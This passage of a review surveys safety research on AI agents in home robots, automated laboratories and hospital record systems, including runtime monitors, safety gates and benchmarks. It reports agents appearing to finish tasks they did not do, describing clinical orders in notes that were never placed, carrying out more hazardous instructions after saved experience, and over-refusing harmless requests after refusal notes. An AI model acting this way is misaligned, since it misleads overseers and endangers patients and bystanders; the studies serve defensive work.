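| InternVL3.5-8B | 54 | 22 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67 | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| HD-Guard | 25 | 15 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38 | 14 | 19 | 29 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 11 | 7 | 26 | 55 |

InternVL3.5-8B did best, with a timely warning in 22% of the clips. It flagged 97% of them at some point, but that figure means little because a program that raised an alarm at the start of every video would score 100%. The model's early alarms came before anything dangerous was visible, so it would probably also raise alarms in safe videos. The benchmark has no safe videos, so it can't measure how often this would happen.

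HD-Guard is the team's own runtime monitor. A fast model labels each frame green, yellow or red. A green label lets the robot continue, and a red one triggers a hardware stop and an alarm. A yellow label sends the recent frames to a larger, slower model, while the fast model keeps checking new frames and can still trigger a stop.

The whole system takes 3.1 seconds on average to respond. In that time, Figure's Helix model would send about 620 movement commands. Pu and colleagues point out that HD-Guard tends to place the danger 2.4 seconds too early, which offsets most of the delay, but that average doesn't help when a particular warning comes late. They also note that such hazards typically unfold within a second. For a tipping cup or a hand in the way, a robot needs something much faster, such as a force sensor that stops the arm on contact.

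The 200 milliseconds allowed in the test may also be too short, because a real arm takes longer to brake when it moves fast or carries something heavy.

The slower model in HD-Guard receives only the last two frames. In one clip it missed a danger because the important clue had appeared earlier and was no longer in view. A robot needs a memory of earlier frames to catch such a danger.

### Acting on an outdated picture of the room

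A robot's memory of a room may be wrong because someone has moved the knife or turned on the hob since the robot last looked. Ding and colleagues point out that an old memory can override a fresh observation when nothing marks the memory as expired.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *WorldLines*, built a memory system, ObsMem, that labels each belief by how far the robot can rely on it. It separates things the robot saw from things people told it. Let $c$ be the number of pieces of contradicting evidence and $n$ the number of events since the last confirmation that could have changed the fact. Let $k$ be the number of people or robots involved in those events, and let $N$, $M$ and $K$ be fixed thresholds. The software applies the first line that fits:

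$$
\text{status} =
\begin{cases}
\text{contradicted} & \text{if } c > 0\\
\text{uncertain} & \text{if } n \ge N, \text{ or } n \ge M \text{ and } k \ge K\\
\text{stale} & \text{if } n > 0, \text{ or the robot only heard about it}\\
\text{fresh} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose the robot saw that the hob was off, and then Bob went into the kitchen to cook. The robot's belief that the hob is off is now stale and may be false. If Bob calls out that he has turned the hob off, the belief is still stale because the robot hasn't seen this for itself. The robot should look again before putting a tea towel on the hob.

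The rule has two gaps that matter for safety. It ignores time, so if a robot saw a cold pan on a lit burner, "pan cold" would count as fresh until some event occurred. The rule also depends on knowing that an event might have changed something. In the test, the simulator provides data on who could observe what, but a robot in a real home would have to work this out from its own sensors, and it may not know that someone has been in the kitchen.

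Zhang and colleagues tested ObsMem on 310 questions about simulated households. An LLM judge gave its answers an average score of 0.71 out of 1, compared with 0.58 for the best of four other memory systems. ObsMem also scored higher on planning, with 0.68 against 0.54, but that test had only 21 tasks. The evidence that the belief labels help is weaker still, because it comes from only six questions about hidden changes. Removing the labels lowered the score on those questions from 0.28 to zero.

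A robot can also appear to have finished a task that it has not done. *Ego2World* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) turns annotated cooking videos into simulated kitchens. The software keeps the true state of the kitchen separate from what the agent believes, and scores success by the true state or by a record of actions that took effect.

One task was to add squash, a fruit concentrate, to a glass. In a run where the software kept clearing the agent's memory, the agent picked up the glass but failed to pick up the squash. It then went through all the remaining steps without pouring anything. Judged by finished steps, the run would have counted as a success. Cheng and colleagues had already warned in the paper's first version, from May 2026, that an agent's actions can closely resemble the recorded procedure and still leave the kitchen in the wrong state.

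Under the stricter scoring, six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded between 8.8% and 17.7% of the time on the 34 tasks that required a particular final state. The models ran without extended reasoning, so these figures may understate what they can do.

In a separate comparison using the model Qwen-Plus, the agent's requests for a new image fell from 976 to 95 when it kept its beliefs in memory throughout. It completed six of 51 tasks either way. Looking less often saves time, but these kitchens change only as the agent works in them. In a home with children, a robot that looks a tenth as often will act on outdated beliefs more often.

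False beliefs can also go unnoticed when the task succeeds. Suppose a robot believes the hob is off and carries a towel across a lit burner, but the towel doesn't catch fire. The towel ends up in the drawer, so a test that checks only the final state would record a success. To find such near misses, testers would have to compare the robot's belief with the true state at each action.

### Experience from harmless chores

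Robots can also save lessons from earlier tasks, which can make them less cautious. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents practise on harmless household tasks from SafeAgentBench and save short notes on how to do them. When the agents later received hazardous instructions, the software added the three most relevant notes to the prompt, but the models themselves did not change.

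All seven models carried out more of the hazardous instructions when they had the notes. With notes from a fixed set of tasks, the rate rose from 21.2% to 29.0% for GPT-4o and from 30.1% to 39.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Longer prompts can change a model's behaviour by themselves, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control. They replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of hazardous instructions each model carried out, this time with notes that kept accumulating as the agents worked:

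| Model | Before practice | With filler of the same length | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2 | 23.4 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1 | 26.8 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3 | 22.7 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 | 16.0 | 24.5 |

The filler had little effect, so the content of the notes must be the cause. Zhao and colleagues explain that the notes describe how to get things done but not when to refuse. A harmless note on lighting a candle for dinner also helps a robot carry out an instruction to light one under a curtain.

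Part of the increase has a less worrying cause. Of the household cases that turned from safe to unsafe, between 18% and 39%, depending on the model, changed mainly because of formatting. Before practice, the agents had failed in these cases because they wrote their commands incorrectly, and the notes fixed that. Such errors are poor protection against harm, since a robot's makers will try to fix them.

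Adding notes about refused tasks reduced the unsafe behaviour, but the agents then refused harmless requests as well. Keeping the guard separate from the planner, with no access to the planner's notes, may work better because practice couldn't weaken the guard, but the study didn't test this. Designers can at least repeat the hazard tests whenever an agent has gained new experience, since a safety score from before deployment may no longer apply.

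### When stopping is itself dangerous

Even a timely, correct warning does not determine what the robot should do next. Cutting the power is the simplest way to stop a machine and is usually right for a circular saw, but it can make some robots cause harm. If a robot is holding a pan of hot oil and its gripper opens without power, the pan falls. A humanoid stays upright because its motors constantly correct its balance, so without power it can fall on someone standing next to it.

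IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop:

- In category 0, the machine loses power immediately.
- In category 1, the machine brakes under control and then loses power.
- In category 2, the machine brakes under control and keeps its power, so it can hold its position.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off. This suits an arm that is bolted to the floor and has brakes in its joints. A humanoid would have to use the braking phase of a category 1 stop to sit or kneel before the power goes off.

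ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. It requires an emergency stop, which a person triggers, and a protective stop, which a safeguard such as a light barrier can trigger. The standard doesn't cover consumer products, so it doesn't apply to a robot in a private kitchen. ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively.

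Safety standards also call for manufacturers to show that the circuits behind these stops very rarely fail. The tests of EMBGuard, HomeGuard and HD-Guard don't provide comparable evidence. A model that misses 9% of hazards in still images can supplement a certified stop but can't replace it.

The type of stop also affects how much a false alarm matters. HD-Guard's red signal triggers a hardware stop, and a quarter of its results in the video test were premature alarms. A premature alarm delays a wheeled robot by a few seconds, but if a humanoid is carrying soup, the stop could cause the accident the monitor was meant to prevent.

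A better response to many warnings is a short action that leaves things safe, such as putting the pan down on the nearest clear, heatproof surface. The planner should choose this action beforehand, because there is no time to plan it once something has gone wrong. For example, before the robot lifts the pan, it could pick a place to set it down and check that the place is free. If it can't find a free place, it should leave the pan where it is.

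### From simulation to physical robots

None of these guards has yet been shown to work on a physical robot. Choi and colleagues used photographs and a simulator, and say they lacked the resources to go further. Lu and colleagues list physical robots as future work. The household memory tests also leave out blurred images and slipping grippers, and Cheng and colleagues caution that their results don't show that kitchen robots are ready for use.

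So far, robots rely on other protection, such as the safety barriers in the BMW pilot and 1X's remote supervisor. If such a pilot has no accidents, that is evidence that the barriers or the supervisor worked, but little evidence of whether a vision-language model would have noticed a danger.

Testers could run a physical test without putting anyone at risk by using a padded dummy, a pan of cold water and a hob that lights up but stays cool. They could measure the time from the first visible sign of danger until the robot is in a safe position, which includes delays from the camera, the model and the brakes. They could also let the robot do ordinary chores for a few weeks and count how often the guard interrupts it unnecessarily.

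## Running experiments in an automated laboratory

Software can check a laboratory command before any equipment moves, but it has less control over what happens afterwards. An experiment can last for hours, and the agent spends most of that time waiting while the reactions continue without its input.

### From the proposal to the next decision

Suppose an agent is looking for a recipe for a soft gel. Its next experiment is to mix two solutions, heat them to 70 °C for 20 minutes, let the mixture cool and measure its stiffness. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that turns such steps into typed calls, which are commands in which each field accepts only a certain kind of value. A call names a role, such as "heater", instead of a particular machine. It also contains the operation, the parameters with their units, the conditions for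 waiting and retrying, and an idempotency key to prevent duplicates.

In this framework, the heating step would go as follows:

1. The model writes a call that sets the heater to 70 °C for 1,200 seconds.
2. The software compares the call with a description of the heater. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the heater accepts 4 to 150 °C and any hold time from zero upwards.
3. The software checks that the mixing has finished and that no other task has reserved the heater.
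4. It sends the command. The heater replies "accepted", which means only that the command is in its queue. "Completed" comes later, once the heater has met the condition for finishing.
5. During the wait, a runtime monitor keeps reading the thermometer.
6. An instrument measures the stiffness and returns the value with its unit, the time, the calibration version and a note on data quality.
7. The agent uses the result to choose the next recipe.

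The range check catches some unit mistakes. If the model gives the temperature in Fahrenheit, it writes 158, and the software rejects the call because the heater's limit is 150. But if the model gives the hold time in minutes, it writes 20, and the software accepts this as 20 seconds.

Each step can fail in its own way:

| Step | Example of a failure | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The mixture gels before it leaves the dispenser | Records of earlier failures with similar recipes |
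| Check | The call asks for 20 seconds instead of 20 minutes | A minimum hold time in the protocol |
| Dispatch | A partly clogged dispenser delivers half the volume | The weight of the vial |
| Wait | The temperature drifts upwards after reaching 70 °C | Continuous readings and an upper limit |
| Measurement | The software receives a ten-minute-old temperature reading | The time attached to the reading |
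| Next decision | The agent treats a failed run as a weak gel | A separate label for failed runs |

*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews laboratories that work with gels, polymers and similar materials, and concludes that the most frequent failures come from violated constraints and poor models of what is feasible. Agents propose mixtures that separate, clog the dispenser or gel too early, or they choose settings that an instrument can't reach. Instruments also drift and reagents age, so a recipe that worked last month may fail today. This ranking is the reviewers' judgement, and they give no counts of failures.

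A failed run can also mislead the agent. If the dispenser clogs and the software records a stiffness of zero, the agent may avoid a good recipe from then on. Chen and colleagues recommend recording each failure with its cause, so that the agent learns which mixtures the equipment can't handle.

### When a valid command is dangerous

The heater's limit of 150 °C protects the heater, but a closed vial of water-based gel could burst well below that temperature. A command can therefore be correct in form and still be dangerous to carry out, a problem that the paper *Safe-SDL* (February 2026) calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap".

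In the paper's main example, an AI planner orders a machine to add all of a catalyst at once. The command is correctly formatted, but the reaction would release heat faster than the reactor could remove it. A simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the command and suggests a slower addition. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the software accepts the new command.

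*Safe-SDL* combines three controls. One is an operational design domain, an idea from self-driving cars, which defines the conditions under which a system may operate. For a laboratory, these include limits on temperature and pressure, areas the robot arm must avoid, and chemicals that must not meet. If $x$ is the state of the laboratory, each limit becomes a function $c_i$, and the laboratory is inside the domain when

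$$c_i(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

For a limit of 80 °C, for example, $c_1(x) = T - 80$.

Another control, a protocol called CRUTD, takes each operation through six phases:

1. *Create:* the planner submits a request.
2. *Read:* the software reserves the equipment and records the current sensor readings.
3. *Undergo:* a simulation runs the operation from start to finish.
4. *Test:* the software compares the simulated run with the limits.
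5. *Do:* the machines carry out the operation while sensors monitor it.
6. *Confirm:* the software checks that the result matches the plan.

The simulation should cover the whole operation because a check of the final state alone could miss a brief temperature spike. The protocol borrows the idea of a "rollback" after a failure from database transactions, but a rollback cannot remove a catalyst from a reaction. As with a queued drug order, the software should also recheck the readings just before it starts the machines, because they may change during a slow simulation.

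The remaining control, a control barrier function, limits the machines while they run. Let $h = 80 - T$ be the distance to the temperature limit. The controller doesn't let this distance shrink faster than a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of itself per minute:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad \frac{dT}{dt} \le \gamma\,(80 - T)$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ per minute, the mixture can warm by at most 2 °C per minute at 60 °C and 0.2 °C per minute at 78 °C. If the agent requests a setting that would heat the mixture faster, the controller substitutes the closest setting that satisfies the condition.

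This works only if the controller can influence the temperature enough. Once all the catalyst is in the reactor, even full cooling may be too weak, so the software has to reject the command before it runs. That decision depends on how accurate the simulation is. *Safe-SDL* describes simulations as accurate enough for well-understood reactions and recommends cautious limits for new ones. Research laboratories often want to study new reactions, for which the simulation is likely to be least reliable.

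The February paper reports no measurements from testing its controls. It cites benchmarks in which language models miss laboratory hazards. Those results are a good reason to have controls outside the model, but they don't show that these controls work. The paper presents the catalyst case as a real intervention, but doesn't name the reaction or report how often the software catches such commands. Other designers have started to use similar limits. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) puts limits on container volumes, stirring speeds and chemical combinations into a simulation that runs before each experiment.

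Some failures get past any check on commands. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that produced an unwanted by-product as well as the intended compound. The two had the same mass-to-charge ratio, so the mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish them, and the system continued with the wrong material. The remedy was a second measurement based on a different principle.

### Measuring how close a run came to its limit

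A range check looks at one value at a time. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about measurements that change over time, so a rule can also cover order and duration. One such rule for the gel is: "after heating starts, the temperature stays below 80 °C until cooling is confirmed, which must happen within 60 minutes." In symbols:

$$\Box\,\big(\text{heating starts} \rightarrow (T < 80)\;\, \mathcal{U}_{[0,60]}\;\, \text{cooling confirmed}\big)$$

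The box means "always" and $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) gives the standard definition of "until", which requires the second event to happen. So the rule is broken if nobody confirms cooling within the hour, even if the mixture never gets too hot. Without a deadline, the software could wait indefinitely for the confirmation.

Here are five invented readings:

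| Minutes after heating starts | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 22 | 64 | 76 | 73 | 51 |
| Cooling confirmed | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Distance to the limit (°C) | 58 | 16 | 4 | 7 | – |

Cooling is confirmed at 40 minutes, so the temperature limit applies to the first four readings. The safety margin, which specialists call robustness, is the smallest distance among them:

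$$\rho = \min(58,\; 16,\; 4,\; 7) = 4\ ^\circ\mathrm{C}$$

A positive margin means that the run satisfied the rule, and a negative one means that it broke the rule (*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, 2026). If the third reading had been 83 °C, the margin would have been −3 °C, but the average of the four readings would have been only 60.5 °C, which would have hidden the problem.

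While the experiment is running, the software has only an incomplete record and can't yet determine whether the run will satisfy the rule. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) shows how to evaluate rules on such records. In the gel example, the margin is 4 °C after 20 minutes, and later readings can only lower it or leave it unchanged. If the laboratory requires at least 5 °C, the software can step in at that point, before the mixture reaches 80 °C. Software libraries such as *RTAMT* (2025) calculate these margins for robots and other machines, so engineers don't have to write such monitors from scratch.

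The calculated margin is wrong if the readings miss the mixture's highest temperature. The mixture warmed by 42 °C in the first ten minutes, so it could easily have passed 80 °C and cooled again between the readings at 20 and 30 minutes. A thermometer in the heating block may also not detect a hot spot in the vial. The laboratory therefore needs frequent readings and a required margin larger than the likely measurement error.

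### Monitoring the wait and aborting safely

Zhang and colleagues use signal temporal logic in the safety gate of their October 2026 framework. They also call this gate Safe-SDL, and this paper and the February one share a corresponding author, but the designs differ. The October gate checks a call's format and whether equipment is available before dispatch, then monitors safety rules while the machines run. It doesn't simulate the reaction first, so the catalyst command from the February paper would probably pass unless the laboratory had limited how fast a machine may add catalyst. The monitor would then detect the problem only once the temperature was rising. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that chemical hazards outside the written rules need separate controls and human approval.

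The gate's example rule covers temperature $T$, contact force $F$ and the distance $d$ between the robot and protected glassware. These have different units, so Zhang and colleagues divide each distance to its limit by a fixed scale $s$ and take the smallest result:

$$m_t = \min\left\{\frac{T_{\text{crit}} - T_t}{s_T},\; \frac{F_{\max} - \lVert F_t\rVert}{s_F},\; \frac{d_t - d_{\text{safe}}}{s_d}\right\}$$

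Suppose the mixture is 4 °C below its limit with a scale of 10 °C, the force is 3 newtons below its limit with a scale of 5 newtons, and the arm is 5 mm beyond its minimum distance from the glassware with a scale of 50 mm. Dividing each difference by its scale gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, and the margin is the smallest of these, 0.1. If the laboratory requires a margin of 0.15, the gate intervenes because of the arm. With a distance scale of 20 mm, the arm's value would be 0.25 and the gate would not intervene, so whoever chooses the scales also decides which dangers count most.

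The monitor runs separately from the model, so it keeps working while the agent waits. It intervenes if the margin is too small, a reading is invalid or too old, or a device stops sending its regular connection signal. The software then blocks pending commands and puts the equipment into a safe state. If the device supports recovery, the software attempts it, and the run ends in a state called SafeAbort. Too many retries or a missed deadline also end the run.

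The safe state has to suit the experiment. In the example description of the heater, the fallback is a safe temperature. Cutting the power can cause harm, as it can with some robots. During a heat-releasing reaction, for example, it would stop the stirrer and the cooling pump. If a gel experiment is aborted, the dispenser might need to flush itself before the mixture sets inside.

The framework is still mostly a design. Zhang and colleagues have built a basic log and the software that controls devices. They have not trained the model that would write the calls or validated the framework on laboratory hardware, and they have no safety statistics. To test the framework, they propose introducing faults such as overheating or a slipping grip, then measuring how many hazardous actions the gate stops, how many normal ones it blocks, and how long the equipment takes to reach a safe state.

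### Gates that have run

A safety gate has already worked on real physics equipment. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) let an agent write its own control code and run experiments on trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in place by electric fields. Before a script reaches the equipment, the gate runs it in a simulator, lists every operation and compares each one with the limits for that device. If a device has no limits on file, the gate blocks the script until a person decides. An approved script receives a token that works only for that exact script.

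Using Claude Opus 4.8, the agent built a full set of calibration routines on the real apparatus. Wang and colleagues prevented it from operating the most dangerous equipment. The gate rejects any script that operates the device for releasing oxygen, and the oven that supplies the atoms isn't connected to the agent's system. Neither restriction relies on the model's judgement. The gate needs the simulation to detect that a script would operate the oxygen device, but leaving the oven unconnected requires no check, and other laboratories could easily copy that.

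The gate cannot fully check scripts whose operations depend on a measurement, which matters for self-driving laboratories. Its simulator always returns a light measurement of zero, so if a script does one thing after a low reading and another after a high one, the gate checks only the low-reading case. The calibration scripts avoided this problem because all their operations were fixed in advance. The agent read the results afterwards and submitted a new script, which also went through the gate. A chemistry laboratory could work the same way if its reactions are slow enough to allow a new check after each measurement.

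The gate also doesn't assess whether an experiment makes sense. The calibration work shows that an agent can do useful research behind such a gate, but it doesn't show how much damage the gate prevented.

People have to write the limits for a gate like this, but most laboratory safety rules exist only as text in manuals. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate such rules into checks that software can run. For example, a warning not to mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, becomes a check on every pouring, transferring or mixing action. If the target container already holds the other chemical, the software blocks it.

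In a simulated laboratory, the rate of unsafe events was 23.8% with the complete system, 39.5% when an untrained version of the same model translated the rules, and 34.2% with simple text matching. The training helped, but many unsafe events remained. On rules from unfamiliar sources, the system's translation exactly matched the correct formal condition in only 23.1% of cases, although some of the other translations may have meant the same thing. A laboratory could have a chemist check each translated rule before using it, which would take time but only once per rule.

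### Recognising hazards on the bench

A gate can enforce only the limits it has, so the model also needs to recognise hazards that no rule covers. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on 164 laboratory tasks. The models received an instruction and images of a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, taken by cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. They didn't control the robot, so the test covers only the proposal step.

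Each task belongs to one of four risk levels, which determine the right response:

| Level | Situation | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Harmless, such as moving an inert object | Carry out the task |
| S1 | Low risk, such as handling intact glassware | Carry it out with checks |
| S2 | Moderate risk, such as broken glass or an open reagent bottle | Stop and alert someone |
| S3 | High risk, such as a possible violent reaction | Refuse |

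The models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions. In a second part, they had to identify the hazards in a scene, judge the risk and write a plan. People scored 92.0% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 78.5% for the best model, o3. The gap was much larger in the second part, where people scored 87.3 out of 100 and the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 53.7.

Good answers to multiple-choice questions didn't guarantee good plans. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 73.2% on the questions, but 41.7 and 51.2 in the second part. The safety score averages ten measures, including how closely a model's list of hazards matches the experts' list, so a score of 53.7 doesn't mean the model acts safely about half the time. The results for tasks at the two higher risk levels are easier to interpret. GPT-5.2 underestimated the risk in 32.9% of those tasks, the smaller GPT-5 mini in 14.3%, and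 people in 5.5%.

The models had particular trouble with transparent glassware. They focused more on opaque, high-contrast objects and often missed glass containers. Sharper images helped, and the wrist cameras were especially useful for judging hazards up close. A laboratory could also put coloured tape or machine-readable labels on its glassware, which would be easier than waiting for better models.

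Some of the scores depend on GPT-4o, which graded the plans. It gave its own plans 78.4 out of 100, but only 32.9% of them matched the experts' plans closely enough to pass. People's plans scored 88.4, and 85.4% of them passed. The large gap between GPT-4o's score and its pass rate suggests that the grading was too generous, although a plan can differ from the experts' and still be safe. GPT-5.2 also helped write the tasks, which may have given it an advantage. The test dates from March 2026 and doesn't cover the newest models.

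### How much autonomy to allow

Both Safe-SDL papers describe levels of autonomy, but they measure different things. The February paper ranks laboratories by how closely people supervise them, and Zhang and colleagues by what the system can do:

| Level | February paper: supervision | October paper: capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the work and the AI advises | – |
| 1 | A person approves every step | Follows a script or a remote operator |
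| 2 | The AI acts while a person watches continuously | Carries out a protocol using camera images |
| 3 | The AI acts alone within strict limits, with a person on standby | Adapts an experiment to its measurements |
| 4 | The AI works for long periods with occasional checks | Tests hypotheses across batches and instruments |
| 5 | No supervision, which is only theoretical at present | – |

A laboratory can therefore be at level 3 for capability and level 1 for supervision. For example, an agent might adjust the heating time after each measurement, but with a chemist approving every change. This combination may be sensible for a new reaction.

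The February paper recommends that a laboratory move from level 2 to level 3 only after a record of incident-free operations, typically hundreds. After an incident, it should drop back until people have found and fixed the cause. Hundreds of operations may be too few for a fast laboratory. PoLARIS would finish 300 runs in 30 hours. Even if none went wrong, its error rate could still be about 1%, or two or three errors a day. The number of runs a laboratory needs should depend on how many it plans to do unsupervised and how much harm one error could cause. A new reagent or instrument is a reason to start the count again.

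## Placing orders in a patient's record

In a hospital, several steps lie between an agent's decision to order a drug and the patient taking it, and software or a person can stop a wrong order at each one.

### One potassium order, step by step

Suppose a doctor asks an agent to check Maria Lopez's potassium level and order a replacement if it is low.

1. *Identify the patient.* The agent searches by name and finds a record number. If the hospital has two patients called Maria Lopez and the agent picks the wrong one, it may do everything else correctly for the wrong woman.
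2. *Read the result.* The agent requests the potassium results and looks for the latest. A server often sends long lists in batches, so the newest result may not be in the first batch. The agent may also skip this step and use a value from an old note.
3. *Apply the dosing rule.* The threshold is 3.5 mmol/L, so a result of 3.2 again calls for 30 milliequivalents. Even simple code can get this wrong. Most programming languages calculate 3.5 − 3.2 as slightly less than 0.3, so a program that rounds down to whole steps of 0.1 would order 20.
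4. *Write the request.* The FHIR request contains the patient, a code for the drug, the dose, the unit and the route. A wrong code orders a different drug. A wrong unit can make the dose useless, since 30 milligrams of potassium chloride contain only about 0.4 milliequivalents of potassium.
5. *Obtain sign-off.* A clinician approves the order. The dose may look reasonable to her if the screen doesn't show that the blood test is a week old.
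6. *Confirm that the record accepted it.* The server returns an identifier for the new order or an error message. The agent may overlook the error, or report an order that it never sent.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) inserted eight errors, including most of these errors, into correct runs to test whether other models would notice them. She also graded the possible harm using fixed rules, which no clinician has reviewed. A potassium or magnesium dose ten times too high is in the top grade, which includes permanent harm and death. A dose ten times too low is one grade lower.

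Ordinary software can prevent some of these errors. It can calculate the dose itself, reject a unit that doesn't match the drug, and refuse an order if the agent hasn't read a recent potassium result. After sending the order, the software can read it back from the record and compare it with what the clinician signed. None of this helps if the agent chose the wrong patient in the first step, because the order will be consistent with the wrong patient's record.

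### Writing to the wrong patient

Klang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, tested whether agents notice errors in patient identity. They built a record system from real emergency department data and told agents to copy diagnosis codes from the heading of each visit into the patient's record. According to a summary in the review *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, the agents copied the codes accurately but wrote them into the wrong patients' records. They missed nearly all cases in which a single digit of a record number had changed.

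Changing one digit of a patient's number can easily produce another patient's number. There are 63 ways to change one digit of a seven-digit number. If a hospital has issued half of all possible numbers at random, about 31 of the resulting numbers belong to other patients. The server would accept an order placed under any of those without an error message.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, another review, points out that an early mistake about a patient's identity can affect every later action, so testers need to examine the whole run as well as the final answer. The neurology review recommends checking identifiers with fixed rules before the agent acts. One such rule tests the check digit, an extra digit calculated from the others, as on a payment card. This test catches any change to a single digit, but not the use of another patient's valid number. To catch that mistake, the software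 can compare a second identifier, such as the date of birth, with the one in the doctor's request.

A stricter option is to prevent the agent from choosing the patient. When the doctor opens Maria Lopez's chart and starts the agent, the software could attach Lopez's record number to every call the agent makes and block access to other charts. This would fail if the doctor had opened the wrong chart. It also wouldn't suit an agent that searches the whole hospital for overdue tests, although that agent could start a separate restricted run for each patient it finds.

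### A benchmark that never places the order

The potassium task comes from *MedAgentBench*, a set of 300 tasks written by two physicians. The tasks include finding a test result, recording a blood pressure and ordering a referral. They use the records of 100 real patients, with identifying details removed and dates shifted. The agent has nine functions for searching the record and writing to it, and must finish within eight rounds. The instructions supply the drug codes and the dosing rule, so the task doesn't test recall of them.

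Half of the tasks require the agent to provide information, and half involve a possible action. In the original tests of January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score, 69.7%. It completed 85.3% of the information tasks but 54.0% of the action tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro completed more of the action tasks (71.3%) but fewer of the information tasks (52.7%).

These scores don't show whether a record system would have accepted the orders. The record server takes about 90 seconds to start. To avoid resetting it after every task, the benchmark's designers send it only the agent's requests to read data. When the agent writes an order, the test software checks that the text has a readable format and reports success, but never forwards the order. The confirmation in the potassium example therefore comes from the test software. A grading program later checks the text of the request against written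 rules.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, confirmed this in 1,000 runs covering 50 of the tasks. The agents issued 189 requests for tests and other services, and the server held none of them afterwards. Some orders went to an address that the server would have rejected, but the software told the agent that they had succeeded, so agents in this test never receive a rejection they could learn from.

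The survey by Ding and colleagues is therefore wrong to say that the benchmark's tool calls "write irreversibly against patient records". The calls write nothing, and the records are copies that no hospital uses for care. The ClinEnv paper, discussed below, makes a related error when it says the benchmark scores the state of the database after each action.

The benchmark is also a weak test of prescribing. According to Ghafouri, only three of the 300 tasks require a medication order, so an agent that never prescribed anything would lose at most one percentage point. The grader misses some unsafe shortcuts too. When Ghafouri removed the required laboratory check from 38 correct runs and left the order in place, the grader passed all 38.

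*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, describes a second version with 300 additional multi-step tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that it also gives the agent better instructions, a memory and simpler tools, and that GPT-4.1 scores 91% with these changes. But the environment is the same, so the higher score is still for orders that no server has accepted.

### Orders that the server stores

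The separate record servers in *PhysicianBench* fix this problem because they save whatever the agent writes. A grading program then searches the task's server for the expected order and checks details such as the drug, dose and frequency.

The 100 tasks are also much longer, with an average of 27 tool calls. They come from real cases at Stanford in which a family doctor asked a specialist for written advice, and they cover 21 specialties. The agent has to find the relevant information, decide what to do, place orders and write a note. Each task has several checkpoints (670 across all tasks), and the agent must pass every checkpoint in a task to complete it. Programs grade some checkpoints and language models grade others.

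In results from May 2026, GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 31.7%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, 18.7%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three of its runs on only 28% of the tasks. Models released since then may do better.

GPT-5.5 could get scores like these while doing well over half of its work correctly. With 6.7 checkpoints per task, an agent that passed each one 89% of the time would complete about 46% of tasks if errors were independent. In practice, one early error often causes several later ones. The strict score is still useful because a single wrong dose in an otherwise excellent plan may harm a patient.

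Averaged across the models, about half of the failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning. The team examined Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 more closely. These models left out something important, such as a dose, a follow-up test or a safety warning, more often than they reached an outright wrong conclusion, which they rarely did.

Another 19% of the failures involved carrying out the action. In these failures, agents using the same two models usually described the right order in the note but never created it. A doctor who reads "CT scan ordered" may wait for a scan that nobody has booked. Software could catch many of these cases by listing the actions in the note and searching the record for each one.

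### The right diagnosis in the wrong plan

In one failed run, an agent found a crucial fact and then ignored it. The patient was a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, in which the body makes too little of the hormone cortisol. She had written to her doctor about tiredness, unstable blood pressure, a fast heartbeat and poor appetite. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had to review her treatment and write a plan.

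The right treatment depends on the cause. In the primary form, also called Addison's disease, the adrenal glands are damaged and usually also make too little aldosterone, a hormone that controls salt and water. Patients often need fludrocortisone to replace it. In the secondary form, the pituitary gland in the brain sends the adrenal glands too weak a signal, but they still make aldosterone, so patients don't need fludrocortisone.

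The agent retrieved a note recording that the patient had secondary adrenal insufficiency, diagnosed in 2019 and attributed to steroid eye drops and opioids. It called the note "very informative" and kept searching. In its final plan, it nevertheless wrote that she had the primary form and recommended starting fludrocortisone at 0.1 milligrams a day.

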